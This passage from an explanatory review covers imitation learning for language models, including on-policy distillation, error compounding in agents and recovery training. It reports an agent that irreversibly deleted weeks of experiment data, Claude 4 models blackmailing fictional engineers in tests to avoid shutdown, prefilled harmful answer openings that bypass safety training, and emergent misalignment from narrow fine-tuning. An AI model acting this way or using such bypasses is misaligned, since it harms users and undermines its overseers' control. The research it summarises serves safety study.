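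These experiments show that the source of the demonstrations matters a great deal, but not exactly why. Nobody checked whether the students could represent the mismatched answers. The answers may instead have been so different from what the students would write that learning them would have taken many more examples.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a mismatch can hurt at a horizon of one, where the whole answer is a single action and errors can't compound over later steps. Suppose an expert always answers correctly, but uses a method the student can't carry out 99% of the time and one the student could learn the other 1%. For each kind of problem, the student has to choose between the learnable method and a wrong one. With 50 kinds of problem and 5,000 demonstrations, each kind appears about 100 times. The chance that none of those 100 demonstrations shows the learnable method is 0.99^100,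 or 37%. The student then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so it fails on about 18% of all problems. If it could copy the expert's main method, one demonstration of each kind of problem would be enough.

Here it helps to ask the expert about the student's own answers. The expert gives the usable method a probability of 1% and the wrong one a probability of zero, so the student can tell which is which by trying both. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found a related benefit. A learner that can query the expert in the situations it reaches itself only needs to represent the expert's value function, rather than its policy. The value function gives the reward to expect after each action if the expert then takes over. It can be much simpler than the policy, for example when the expert has arbitrary habits that don't affect the result. They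 proved that, in general, a learner that can represent only the value function can't learn from recordings alone. In simulated control tasks, their method had its largest advantage over behavior cloning and DAgger when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Liu and colleagues' more favorable result about recordings also covers students that can't represent the teacher. But they measured how close the student comes to the teacher, not how often it is right, and their guarantee assumes that the teacher could plausibly have written anything the student might write. They also showed a way that common on-policy objectives can fail. A bad student may keep reaching a situation that a good student would handle poorly but almost never enter. If training scores both students on the bad student's text, the good one can score worse.

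### A strong expert can be a poor teacher

On-policy queries help only if the teacher's preferences point toward better answers that the student can give. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with answers that are points on a plane, correct if they lie on or above the horizontal axis. The teacher aims two units left of the origin and two units above it, with random scatter. A student that can aim only along the vertical axis copies the teacher's height and is right 97.7% of the time. Another student, which can aim only along the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, gets closest to the teacher by aiming at the origin and is right half the time.

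Real teachers also differ in ways their own scores don't predict. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one teacher with seven billion parameters raised a student's AIME score from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another of the same size raised it only to 27.1%. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher was the least effective. The results depended on whether a teacher gave higher probability to the tokens in a student's correct answers than to those in its incorrect ones.

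A teacher may not need to solve the training problems to help the student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers that had received additional RL with teachers trained by the same recipe as the student. Only the RL-trained teachers helped, and they did so even on sets of problems they had failed to solve, while the others gave no benefit even on problems they had solved. Plausibly, a teacher can favor better reasoning steps without reaching the right answer itself.

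### Noisy experts

An expert may also make mistakes that the learner should not copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that the demonstrator follows a clean expert with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The learner can represent the clean expert and must match its performance, but it sees only the demonstrator's noisy actions. If it learns from recordings alone, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow like 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the horizon.

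| Noise per step, η | 31 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | × 1.03 | × 1.1 | × 2.7 |
| 1% | × 1.4 | × 2.7 | × 23,000 |
| 20% | × 1,000 | × 5 billion | × 10^97 |

The growth is harmless when runs average less than about one error each, but beyond that it soon becomes too fast to be practical. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about states it reaches itself, the number of runs it needs grows no faster than the square of the horizon. The number need not grow at all if the clean expert always acts the same way in the same state and the noise is not too frequent or too concentrated on particular wrong actions.

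Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a task in which a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The noise replaced 20% of the totals with a random digit from 0 to 6, which is right one time in seven, so each total was correct with probability 0.8 + 0.2/7, or 0.8286. After the first error, all later totals were random. Only 0.8286^31, or 0.29%, of the three million demonstrations were correct throughout, which is about 8,800. On average, fewer than five of the 31 totals came before the first error.

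The student learned nothing useful from these demonstrations through SFT. With the same noisy teacher, an on-policy method in which the student always wrote its most likely digit reached perfect accuracy. After a correct partial answer, the teacher gives the right digit 83% of the time and each wrong digit about 3% of the time, so the right digit soon becomes the student's most likely one. The student can then learn the second total from a correct starting point, and so on through the sum.

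Standard on-policy distillation failed completely because the student picked digits at random, in proportion to their probabilities. This put errors into its partial answers, and from then on the teacher's feedback was random too. On-policy data was useful only when the student's text had few enough errors for the teacher's feedback to be informative.

This noise was deliberately severe, whereas a real teacher can often continue sensibly after a mistake. On some shorter sums and with milder noise, errors in the demonstrations even made SFT learn faster, perhaps for the same reason that added noise helped some robots. Without noise in the demonstrations, SFT was the fastest method.

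Sriraman and colleagues also used GSM8K, with a teacher of one billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The clean teacher solved 59.9% of the problems, and the student solved 9.1% before training. On-policy methods did much better than SFT, with the best reaching about 40%. To create a noisy teacher, they made the same model's word choice so random that it often wrote gibberish and solved nothing. With this teacher, only the methods in which the student wrote its most likely tokens improved on the untrained student.

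### Does on-policy distillation help when teacher and student share an architecture?

Sriraman and colleagues say that on-policy distillation beats SFT even when an RL-trained teacher has the same architecture as its student, and they suggest noise as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues set up this case and found no advantage for on-policy distillation, though the two groups' results conflict less than their claims do.

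| | Zhang and colleagues | Sriraman and colleagues, sums | Sriraman and colleagues, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The student's starting model after RL | A small transformer with near-perfect accuracy | A model about four times the student's size |
| Can the student represent the clean teacher? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Result without added noise | SFT and on-policy distillation equal | SFT fastest | On-policy methods much better |
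| Result with added noise | Not tested | Only greedy on-policy methods work | Only greedy on-policy methods help |

When both groups tested a clean teacher that the student could represent, SFT did at least as well. Sriraman and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim about RL-trained language models, including Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, but the comparison in that paper also varied the teacher.

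The two groups also set different targets. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the student matches the teacher, mistakes included, while Sriraman and colleagues want it to match what the teacher would do without those mistakes. SFT could therefore meet the first target without meeting the second.

The closest test so far is *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026). When teacher and student came from the same base model, SFT on the teacher's answers scored less than one point below on-policy distillation, which supports Zhang and colleagues. When a weak teacher trained a much stronger student, the gap grew to as much as 28.4 points. Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because a large network should be able to represent what a small one does. The student probably learned its teacher's mistakes through SFT, which is closer to Sriraman and colleagues' account.

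*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) suggests why a shared base model makes such a difference. If the teacher is the student's base model after further RL, then throughout training the student writes text to which the teacher assigns high probability. If the teacher comes from a different model family, there is a gap from the start between what the student writes and what is likely under the teacher.

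Comparisons between SFT and on-policy distillation often change several things at once. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied them separately in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. With forward KL, the loss behind SFT, it made little difference whether the teacher or the student wrote the text, but reverse KL worked better on the student's text. On-policy data did help models generalize to harder versions of Countdown, but this advantage did not reliably last through later RL. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) had teachers score a fixed set of answers that the student wrote before training. This beat on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs. Some of the benefit attributed to on-policy data may therefore come from the choice of loss, or simply from having a teacher score the student's text.

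Researchers could settle the disagreement by starting teacher and student from the same model, as Zhang and colleagues did, and varying the teacher's noise. They could save the teacher at several stages of its RL training, sample its answers with different amounts of randomness, and use problems whose solutions range from a few dozen to several thousand tokens. They would then train students by SFT and by on-policy distillation, with the same prompts, loss and amount of teacher feedback. They would need both greedy and random versions of the on-policy students. Each student's target would be the cleanest teacher's accuracy.

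If noise explains the advantage of on-policy training, SFT should fall further behind as noise and length increase, and catch up when the teacher is noise-free. If representability explains the advantage, SFT should keep up at every noise level and length. Training another group of students by SFT on only the teacher's correct answers would test whether removing the mistakes works as well as on-policy training.

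### What this means for human-written answers

A person who writes example answers for a language model is a mismatched demonstrator, because the writer has knowledge the model lacks, may reason in ways it can't reproduce, and sometimes makes mistakes. The mistakes are probably the smallest problem for short answers. If a careful writer makes an error that spoils the rest of the answer once in 10,000 tokens on average, about 90% of 1,000-token answers contain no such error. Differences in knowledge are harder to deal with, because even a correct answer can be a bad demonstration if it depends on knowledge the model lacks.

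John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. Suppose the prompt asks when a small town's library opened, and the writer looks it up and answers "1911". A model with this fact stored in its parameters can learn from the example to report stored facts, but a model without it can learn only to memorize the date or, more generally, to produce a plausible year when asked for one. If the writer instead answers "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold facts it has stored. The right demonstration therefore depends on what the model has stored, which the writer can't observe.

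Schulman saw RL as a better way to teach a model when to answer, because RL can reward or penalize the model's own guesses. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and admitting ignorance earns 0, the model does best to answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Ortega and colleagues' example of the doctor's X-ray involves a similar mismatch, but a developer could fix that one by putting the missing information in the prompt, which is not possible when the purpose is to teach the model to answer from memory.

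Gekhman and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2024. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some containing facts it could already recall and others containing facts new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions incorrectly.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found the same pattern and added a control. The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes over the data and reached 93% accuracy on held-out questions. This accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to memorize the unfamiliar facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left those facts out of the training data, so the drop came from the unfamiliar facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

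This confirms that demonstrating unknown facts does harm, but not necessarily in the way Schulman described. A model that gets 93% of held-out questions right must already know most of the answers, so the later drop means it lost access to things it knew. Schulman's argument is about a model guessing confidently when it doesn't know the answer. Research reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing that. One study found that when fine-tuned models can't answer a question, they imitate the training responses for facts they didn't know. Another found that newly learned names become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

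Fine-tuning also does not reliably teach the new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled its training data, but recalled nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

One remedy, similar to what Nguyen and colleagues did with their driving expert, is to test what the model knows and then train it only on answers that rely on those facts. A model with different knowledge would need a different selection of answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes keeping the unfamiliar facts and adding a small number of familiar ones late in training. This reduced hallucination and takes less work, because the whole data set doesn't have to be filtered.

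## Do errors compound when language models carry out long tasks?

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many turns. In each turn it chooses an action, such as a command or a click, and gets the result. Agents are more like robots than chatbots are, because files, websites and tools respond to each action. An agent may also be unable to undo a mistake, such as deleting a file or placing an order, whereas a chatbot can correct a wrong sentence in the next one.

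*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computing, and the run still counted as a success. The mistake was as unrecoverable as driving off a cliff, because an expert who took over afterwards could not have restored the data. The paper's audit of 2,518 runs found only 65 unsafe actions, but 75% of those were irreversible.

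### One mistake makes the next more likely

Rahman and colleagues used labels of right and wrong steps to measure how errors spread. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps were wrong when the previous step was correct, compared with 40.4% when the previous step was wrong. For agents working in a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

Some of this clustering would occur even if errors did not cause one another, because hard tasks produce many errors. If these rates applied to every run, a stretch of wrong steps would average only about 1.7 steps in software tasks and 2.4 in terminal tasks. The number of wrong steps would then grow in proportion to the length of the run, not the square of its length.

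However, a step can be sensible in itself and still build on an earlier mistake. In 84% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct. Agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, which is a better measure of recovery. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such agents, calls the assumption that errors at each step are independent a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It describes runs that either go well or go completely wrong, for reasons that researchers can't yet reliably predict.

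Agents also drift away from the experts they copy. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, by researchers at Scale AI, found that the drift rose sharply between about the 10th and 30th turns and more slowly after that. The expert's own runs stayed close to one another, so the drift was more than ordinary variation. Lauffer's account of the same work, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, notes that student models with 7 and 32 billion parameters drifted by similar amounts. Yet the larger one fixed more than twice as many bugs, so distance from the expert is a poor predictor of how often an agent fails.

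### DAgger with a model as the expert

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested DAgger, the classical remedy for compounding errors, on agents that fix software. The teacher model had 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. At each turn, the system carried out either the teacher's action or the student's, chosen by a weighted coin toss. As usual in DAgger, the teacher labeled every state with the action it would take, and the student trained on those labels by SFT. This requires only the teacher's actions, so commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities can also serve as teachers.

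Training had five rounds of 512 tasks. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. Even in the last rounds, the student had only about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of taking five given turns in a row. The data therefore contains examples of how to continue after a brief slip, but little of what happens when a student has been lost for twenty turns.

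The table gives the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. This benchmark no longer measures what the strongest models can do, so the scores are useful only for comparing training methods.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
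| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, alternating by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. Each lead is about 17 or 18 of the 466 problems tested, so chance may account for part of it, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. SFT had only 684 runs to learn from, far fewer than DAgger. When Li and colleagues matched the amount of data for the smaller student, DAgger reached 26% on a subset of 100 problems, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

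They also measured how far the student's token probabilities were from the teacher's in states the student reached by itself. With SFT, the average KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, since more training on the teacher's states eventually made the student match the teacher less closely in states it reached itself. But overfitting to the teacher's runs could have the same effect. The measurement is also an average over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether disagreement grows from one turn to the next, as it would if errors compounded.

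The evidence on recovery is weaker. Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs by cause. Among submitted fixes that didn't work, 15.9% had syntax or runtime errors after DAgger, compared with 20.3% after SFT. Among runs that submitted nothing, repetitive loops were also less common after DAgger, but each method had only about ten such runs, so the difference is one or two runs. A direct test would have started the student models in damaged states and counted how often they recovered.

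### An expert finishes the student's attempt

Lauffer explains that plain DAgger is awkward for agents because an expert who supplies only one action at a time never produces a complete run that software tests can check. Rereading the history at every step also takes a lot of computing.

In Scale's method, *on-policy expert corrections*, the student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn within the first 30 and finishes the task. Scale doesn't tell the expert that another model took the earlier turns. Scale kept only runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's turns, much as HG-DAgger keeps only the human's actions in robotics.

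A 32-billion-parameter student model initially scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised its score to 36.0%. Training instead on 961 expert takeovers of student runs and 961 complete expert runs raised it to 39.0% with a third less data, and adding more complete runs to this mixture raised it to 40.0%. In early experiments, the mixture did better than either kind of data alone.

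When Scale also trained this student on its own part of each run, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, almost back to its starting point. A 7-billion-parameter student was unaffected. All these runs had succeeded, but Lauffer points out that a successful run can still contain bad habits, such as reading files over and over. Scale normally removed the most repetitive runs, which were less than 4% of the larger student's data. Leaving them in lowered that student's score to 36.4%.

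A student's own runs can still be useful for training. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy distillation to a 9-billion-parameter student's attempts at software tasks, including the failed ones. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.9% to 60.5% or 61.7%, depending on how the teacher's scores were used. SFT on the teacher's runs lowered it to 54.8%, although that comparison is unfair to SFT because the teacher's failed runs were also left in. Students seem to benefit from training on states they reached themselves, but only if the feedback on what to do there comes from another source.

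Those states don't have to be collected during training. He and colleagues also had the teacher score a fixed set of runs that the student had produced before training. Across three software benchmarks, this worked about as well as collecting new runs throughout training, and it used 41% as much computation for the same student.

### Successful expert runs get close

Agents can learn a lot from expert runs alone. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training agents on software problems and difficult research questions: SFT on successful teacher runs and on-policy distillation. The stronger student's software runs averaged 85 turns. In the distillation version shown here, the student trained on one random turn from each run.

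| Training | Software, stronger student | Research questions | Software, weaker student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation or SFT | 53.2% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 54.7% | 46.1% | 17.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 57.7% | 47.1% | 20.3% |

SFT scored within three points of distillation in all three cases. Its gain was about three quarters as large as distillation's in two cases and a third as large in the other. Covariate shift may explain part of the gap, but the methods also used different losses.

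In another experiment, Hou and colleagues changed only the states in which they trained a student. The student responded at points in stored runs, and the teacher scored its responses. With only the teacher's runs, the student scored 53.7% on software problems. The score rose to 55.1% when a student had started one in ten of the runs, and the gain grew to 2.6 points when they left out responses on which the teacher was unsure. Using only the teacher's runs but choosing the most instructive turns with hindsight helped more, raising the score to 57.3%.

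The teacher was also less certain just after a takeover. Its confidence was low for 35% of responses in the first three turns, compared with 26% over all turns after the takeover. Like the drone pilots, a model may be a less reliable expert in situations it would not have got into on its own.

### How often agents recover by themselves

In ordinary use, agents fix many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,403 errors. Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. On shared desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%, so these rates may soon be out of date. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three coding agents from leading companies corrected 70% of 590 errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a much smaller model recovered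 from only 19% of its wrong steps.

Feedback seems to matter as much as the model. The agents in *LH-Bench* recovered from more than 85% of errors that produced a clear message from a compiler or similar tool, but from only 17% of ambiguous configuration problems. *ASIWorld* (2026) found the same pattern in a survival game, where most agents eventually dealt with explicit errors but did worse when nothing prompted them to act.

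Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, yet solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but succeeded only 19% of the time. A good test suite keeps a coding agent's small errors from growing, roughly as a position controller does for a robot arm. Errors are most likely to compound where the environment gives no signal that something has gone wrong.

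Hidden errors are much harder to repair. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had computer-using agents resume their own failed runs 0 to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, without warning them about it. GPT 5.5 did best, completing 25.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Half of the errors had taken 17 steps or more to become visible. Agents finished the task only slightly more often when they recognized the problem (15.6% of runs) than when they didn't (12.2%).

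This doesn't contradict Duan and colleagues' higher rates. They counted all errors in ordinary runs, including those an agent fixed at once, whereas Hu and colleagues started from errors an agent had already failed to fix. Duan and colleagues also counted a local repair as a recovery even if the task later failed. In *SecondChance* (2026), complete recovery was rare even when agents received a repair plan. On one of its benchmarks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's test had left the original error in place.

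Hu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that agents need examples of recovering from errors, which expert runs lack. They used SFT to train two copies of a 35-billion-parameter model, one on ordinary successful runs and the other on about 8,600 runs that began with a real failure and ended in a repair. Both training sets had the same number of tokens and came from the same workflows. Before this training, the model recognized 19.9% of the errors it inherited. This rose to 23.6% after training on successful runs and 35.2% after training on recoveries. The share of ordinary tasks it solved from a clean start, at least once in three attempts, rose from 9.2% to 13.8% with successful runs and 24.5% with recoveries.

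The model learned this without DAgger or any new practice during training. Most of the repairs came from the original model, which attempted them with hints about the error. Hu and colleagues removed these hints from the training data. A stronger model helped when those attempts failed. But complete recovery remained uncommon. When the trained model resumed the original model's failed runs 20 or more steps after the error, it completed none of the tasks.

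### Slips, failed recovery and missing skills

Agents can have the same low success rate on long tasks for different reasons. If three agents each complete 37% of tasks with 100 steps, one may slip often, another may recover poorly from its mistakes, and the third may lack a skill that some of the tasks require.

| Agent | Chance of a slip per step | Slips repaired | Tasks that need a skill it lacks | Solved at least once in three attempts |
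|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, but never recovers | 1% | None | None | 75% |
| Careless, but recovers well | 5% | 80% | None | 75% |
| Missing a skill | None | None needed | 63% | 37% |

Repeated attempts at the same tasks identify the third agent, because it fails on the same ones every time. Labeling each step distinguishes the first two from each other. If the tasks were twice as long, the first two agents would complete 13% of them, while the third would still complete 37% if the longer tasks required no new skills. Longer real tasks usually do require more skills, so a lower success rate on them is not enough to show that errors compound.

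Real agents have all three problems at once. To separate them, researchers could save the full state of the computer at several points while a student and an expert each carry out the same task, then let each model continue from both sets of states. They would need to compare states with the same amount of work remaining.

- If the student repeatedly fails at the same step even from the expert's state, it probably lacks a skill.
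- If it fails at different steps on different attempts, it makes too many slips.
- If it succeeds from the expert's states but fails from its own, and the expert succeeds from both, the student's problem is recovery.
- If the expert also fails from the student's states but succeeds from its own, the damage may be beyond repair.

Scale's data covers part of this test. When the expert took over from the 32-billion-parameter student, 62.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 36% when the student worked alone, so many of the student's unfinished attempts could still be repaired. The expert had solved all of these problems before, but it might have failed some of them on another attempt from the start, so the remaining 38% doesn't show how often the student's mistakes were beyond repair.

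Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the ability to recover from mistakes is partly separate from general skill. From a clean start, Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of ordinary tasks at least once in three attempts, while the model trained on recoveries solved 24.5%. But when both models resumed Kimi-K3's failed runs right after the mistake, the model trained on recoveries completed 16.6% and Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. This comparison somewhat favors the model trained on recoveries, because it used only tasks on which Kimi-K3 had already failed.

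## Do demonstrated answers cover unusual requests?

A developer's example answers may mostly respond to single questions in English, but users can write to the model in Zulu, argue with it for forty messages, or put it in charge of an email account. Alignment therefore also has a long tail of situations that are rare or missing in the demonstrations and where a bad response could do harm.

Rare requests to a language model differ from rare road hazards because users can deliberately look for requests that the demonstrations don't cover. A hazard that occurs once in a million miles stays rare because almost nobody tries to cause it. But if a model mishandles a request that comes up once in ten million ordinary conversations, a person who discovers this can repeat the request ten times in an afternoon and tell others about it. The frequency of a request in past conversations is therefore a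 poor guide to the harm it could do.

Pretraining may fill some of the gaps, though. A network trained only to imitate driving recordings has no other source of knowledge, whereas a language model has learned about poisons from text in many languages before it trains on any refusals. But developers don't always want what the model learns in pretraining.

### Missing tools and missing languages

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in what the training covered. Nearly all of the alignment training at the time consisted of chat, while in the tests the model used tools on its own. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving like the AIs in its pretraining text, including science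 fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude.

A few examples can close some gaps, as when 30 example dialogues fixed most of LIMA's failures in longer conversations. But adding examples can also make a model less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training smaller models on a stronger model's refusals of harmful requests. Every smaller model became more likely to comply with such requests, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The effect on languages outside the training data varied with the base model. Removing borderline refusals from the data reduced the damage and sometimes reversed it.

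### Safety training that changes only the opening

Even when demonstrations cover a request, the model may learn little more than how to begin its answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after their developers' safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from pretraining that a refusal is rarely followed by compliance.

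Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the first few words of an answer, and Qi and colleagues found that this was mostly what happened in the models they tested. When they fed harmful answers to each model with and without safety training, the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.001 but, once it has begun, continues with probability 0.9. It gives a complete harmful answer less than once in a thousand attempts, so it looks safe in ordinary tests. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama gave harmful content in 42% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57%. They argue that several known ways around safeguards work by changing how an answer starts.

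This is a form of covariate shift. People who write example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through. Training on the model's own answers doesn't solve the problem either. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts to explain the crime, so RLHF has almost nothing to penalize. On-policy data leaves out states that the learner reaches only when someone else puts it there.

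*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the change stays near the beginning of the response. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already predicts much of what follows, so the later tokens produce little training signal. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, gradient descent mainly changes the model's predictions for the early tokens.

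### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train the model on bad starts. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to write the refusal directly after the request. The other half, the software first inserted k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random from 1 to 100, and the model learned to write the refusal from there. The objective also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to preserve its usual behavior:

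minimize 0.2 · E[−log π(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(original answer | ordinary request)].

The method closely resembles the one Pomerleau used for ALVINN in 1991.

| Step | ALVINN's shifted images | Recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Start with good behavior | A camera image with the driver's steering | A harmful request with a refusal |
| Create a mistake | Shift the image by up to 1.75 meters | Insert up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer |
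| Find the correction | Calculate the steering that leads back | Use the same refusal |
| Avoid teaching the mistake | Train only on the corrected steering | Train only on the refusal, not the inserted text |
| Preserve normal behavior | Keep the original image | Leave half the refusals unaltered and add ordinary requests |

ChauffeurNet's altered paths followed the same pattern, but harmful answers are unusually simple to correct because a refusal is appropriate at any point. The right way to repair a mathematical proof, by contrast, depends on what has gone wrong in it.

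After this training, Llama continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases instead of 42.1% when given five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 4.5% instead of 57.0% when given 40. It became slightly less helpful in a general test, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. However, the safety tests used at most 40 inserted tokens, well within the range covered in training.

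Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer starts in *Any-Depth Alignment*. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, a Gemma model with recovery training refused to continue in 47–61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% without this training. The benefit of recovery training shrank as the harmful start got longer.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless text deep into an answer. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the text. A simple classifier using the activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy, and well-aligned models often refused as soon as the marker appeared. These models evidently had information about what was harmful, but their training had tied refusal to the start of a turn.

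*ShallowDefend* (2026) uses this in longer conversations by training a model to write an explicit safety decision before each reply. Other researchers have tried to extend the effect of training further into the answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, averaged over three models. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

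### Recovering from bad reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, a bad start to that reasoning can also make the answer less safe. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began four models' reasoning with the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The four models' safety scores fell by an average of 36.4%.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach recovery. Their method, RECAP, is unrelated to Physical Intelligence's method of the same name. Some training prompts included the start of another model's flawed reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The model had to continue from there, and its reward depended on the final answer. Like ALVINN's shifted images, these examples taught corrections in both directions. A model that practiced only on unsafe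 starts might learn to refuse too much.

Average scores rose by 12.3% on openly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, compared with the same kind of RL without flawed starts. Helpfulness on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 7.8%. The gains also appeared on ordinary prompts with no flawed reasoning inserted, so practice in recovering improved the models' behavior more widely, as it did for the computer-using agents trained on repaired runs.

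### When a few examples spread too far

Demonstrations can also change behavior in unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

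In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any one area made GPT-4o misbehave on a set of 44 unrelated prompts, while training on correct answers did not. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share of bad data had to reach 75%.

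Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villainous or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so training on it strengthens those characters and makes the model more likely to show their other behavior too. As a toy example, suppose a model starts with a 0.1% weight on a malicious character, who writes insecure code 90% of the time, and the rest on a careful character, who does so 5% of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 18, so by Bayes' rule three of them raise its weight to about 85%. Real fine-tuning is slower and messier, but the example shows how narrow data can have broad effects if it selects among behaviors the model already has.

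Several experiments support this account. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's activations they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. The pattern became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that strengthening single features of this kind in four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant pattern before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that it is a cause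 and not just a by-product.

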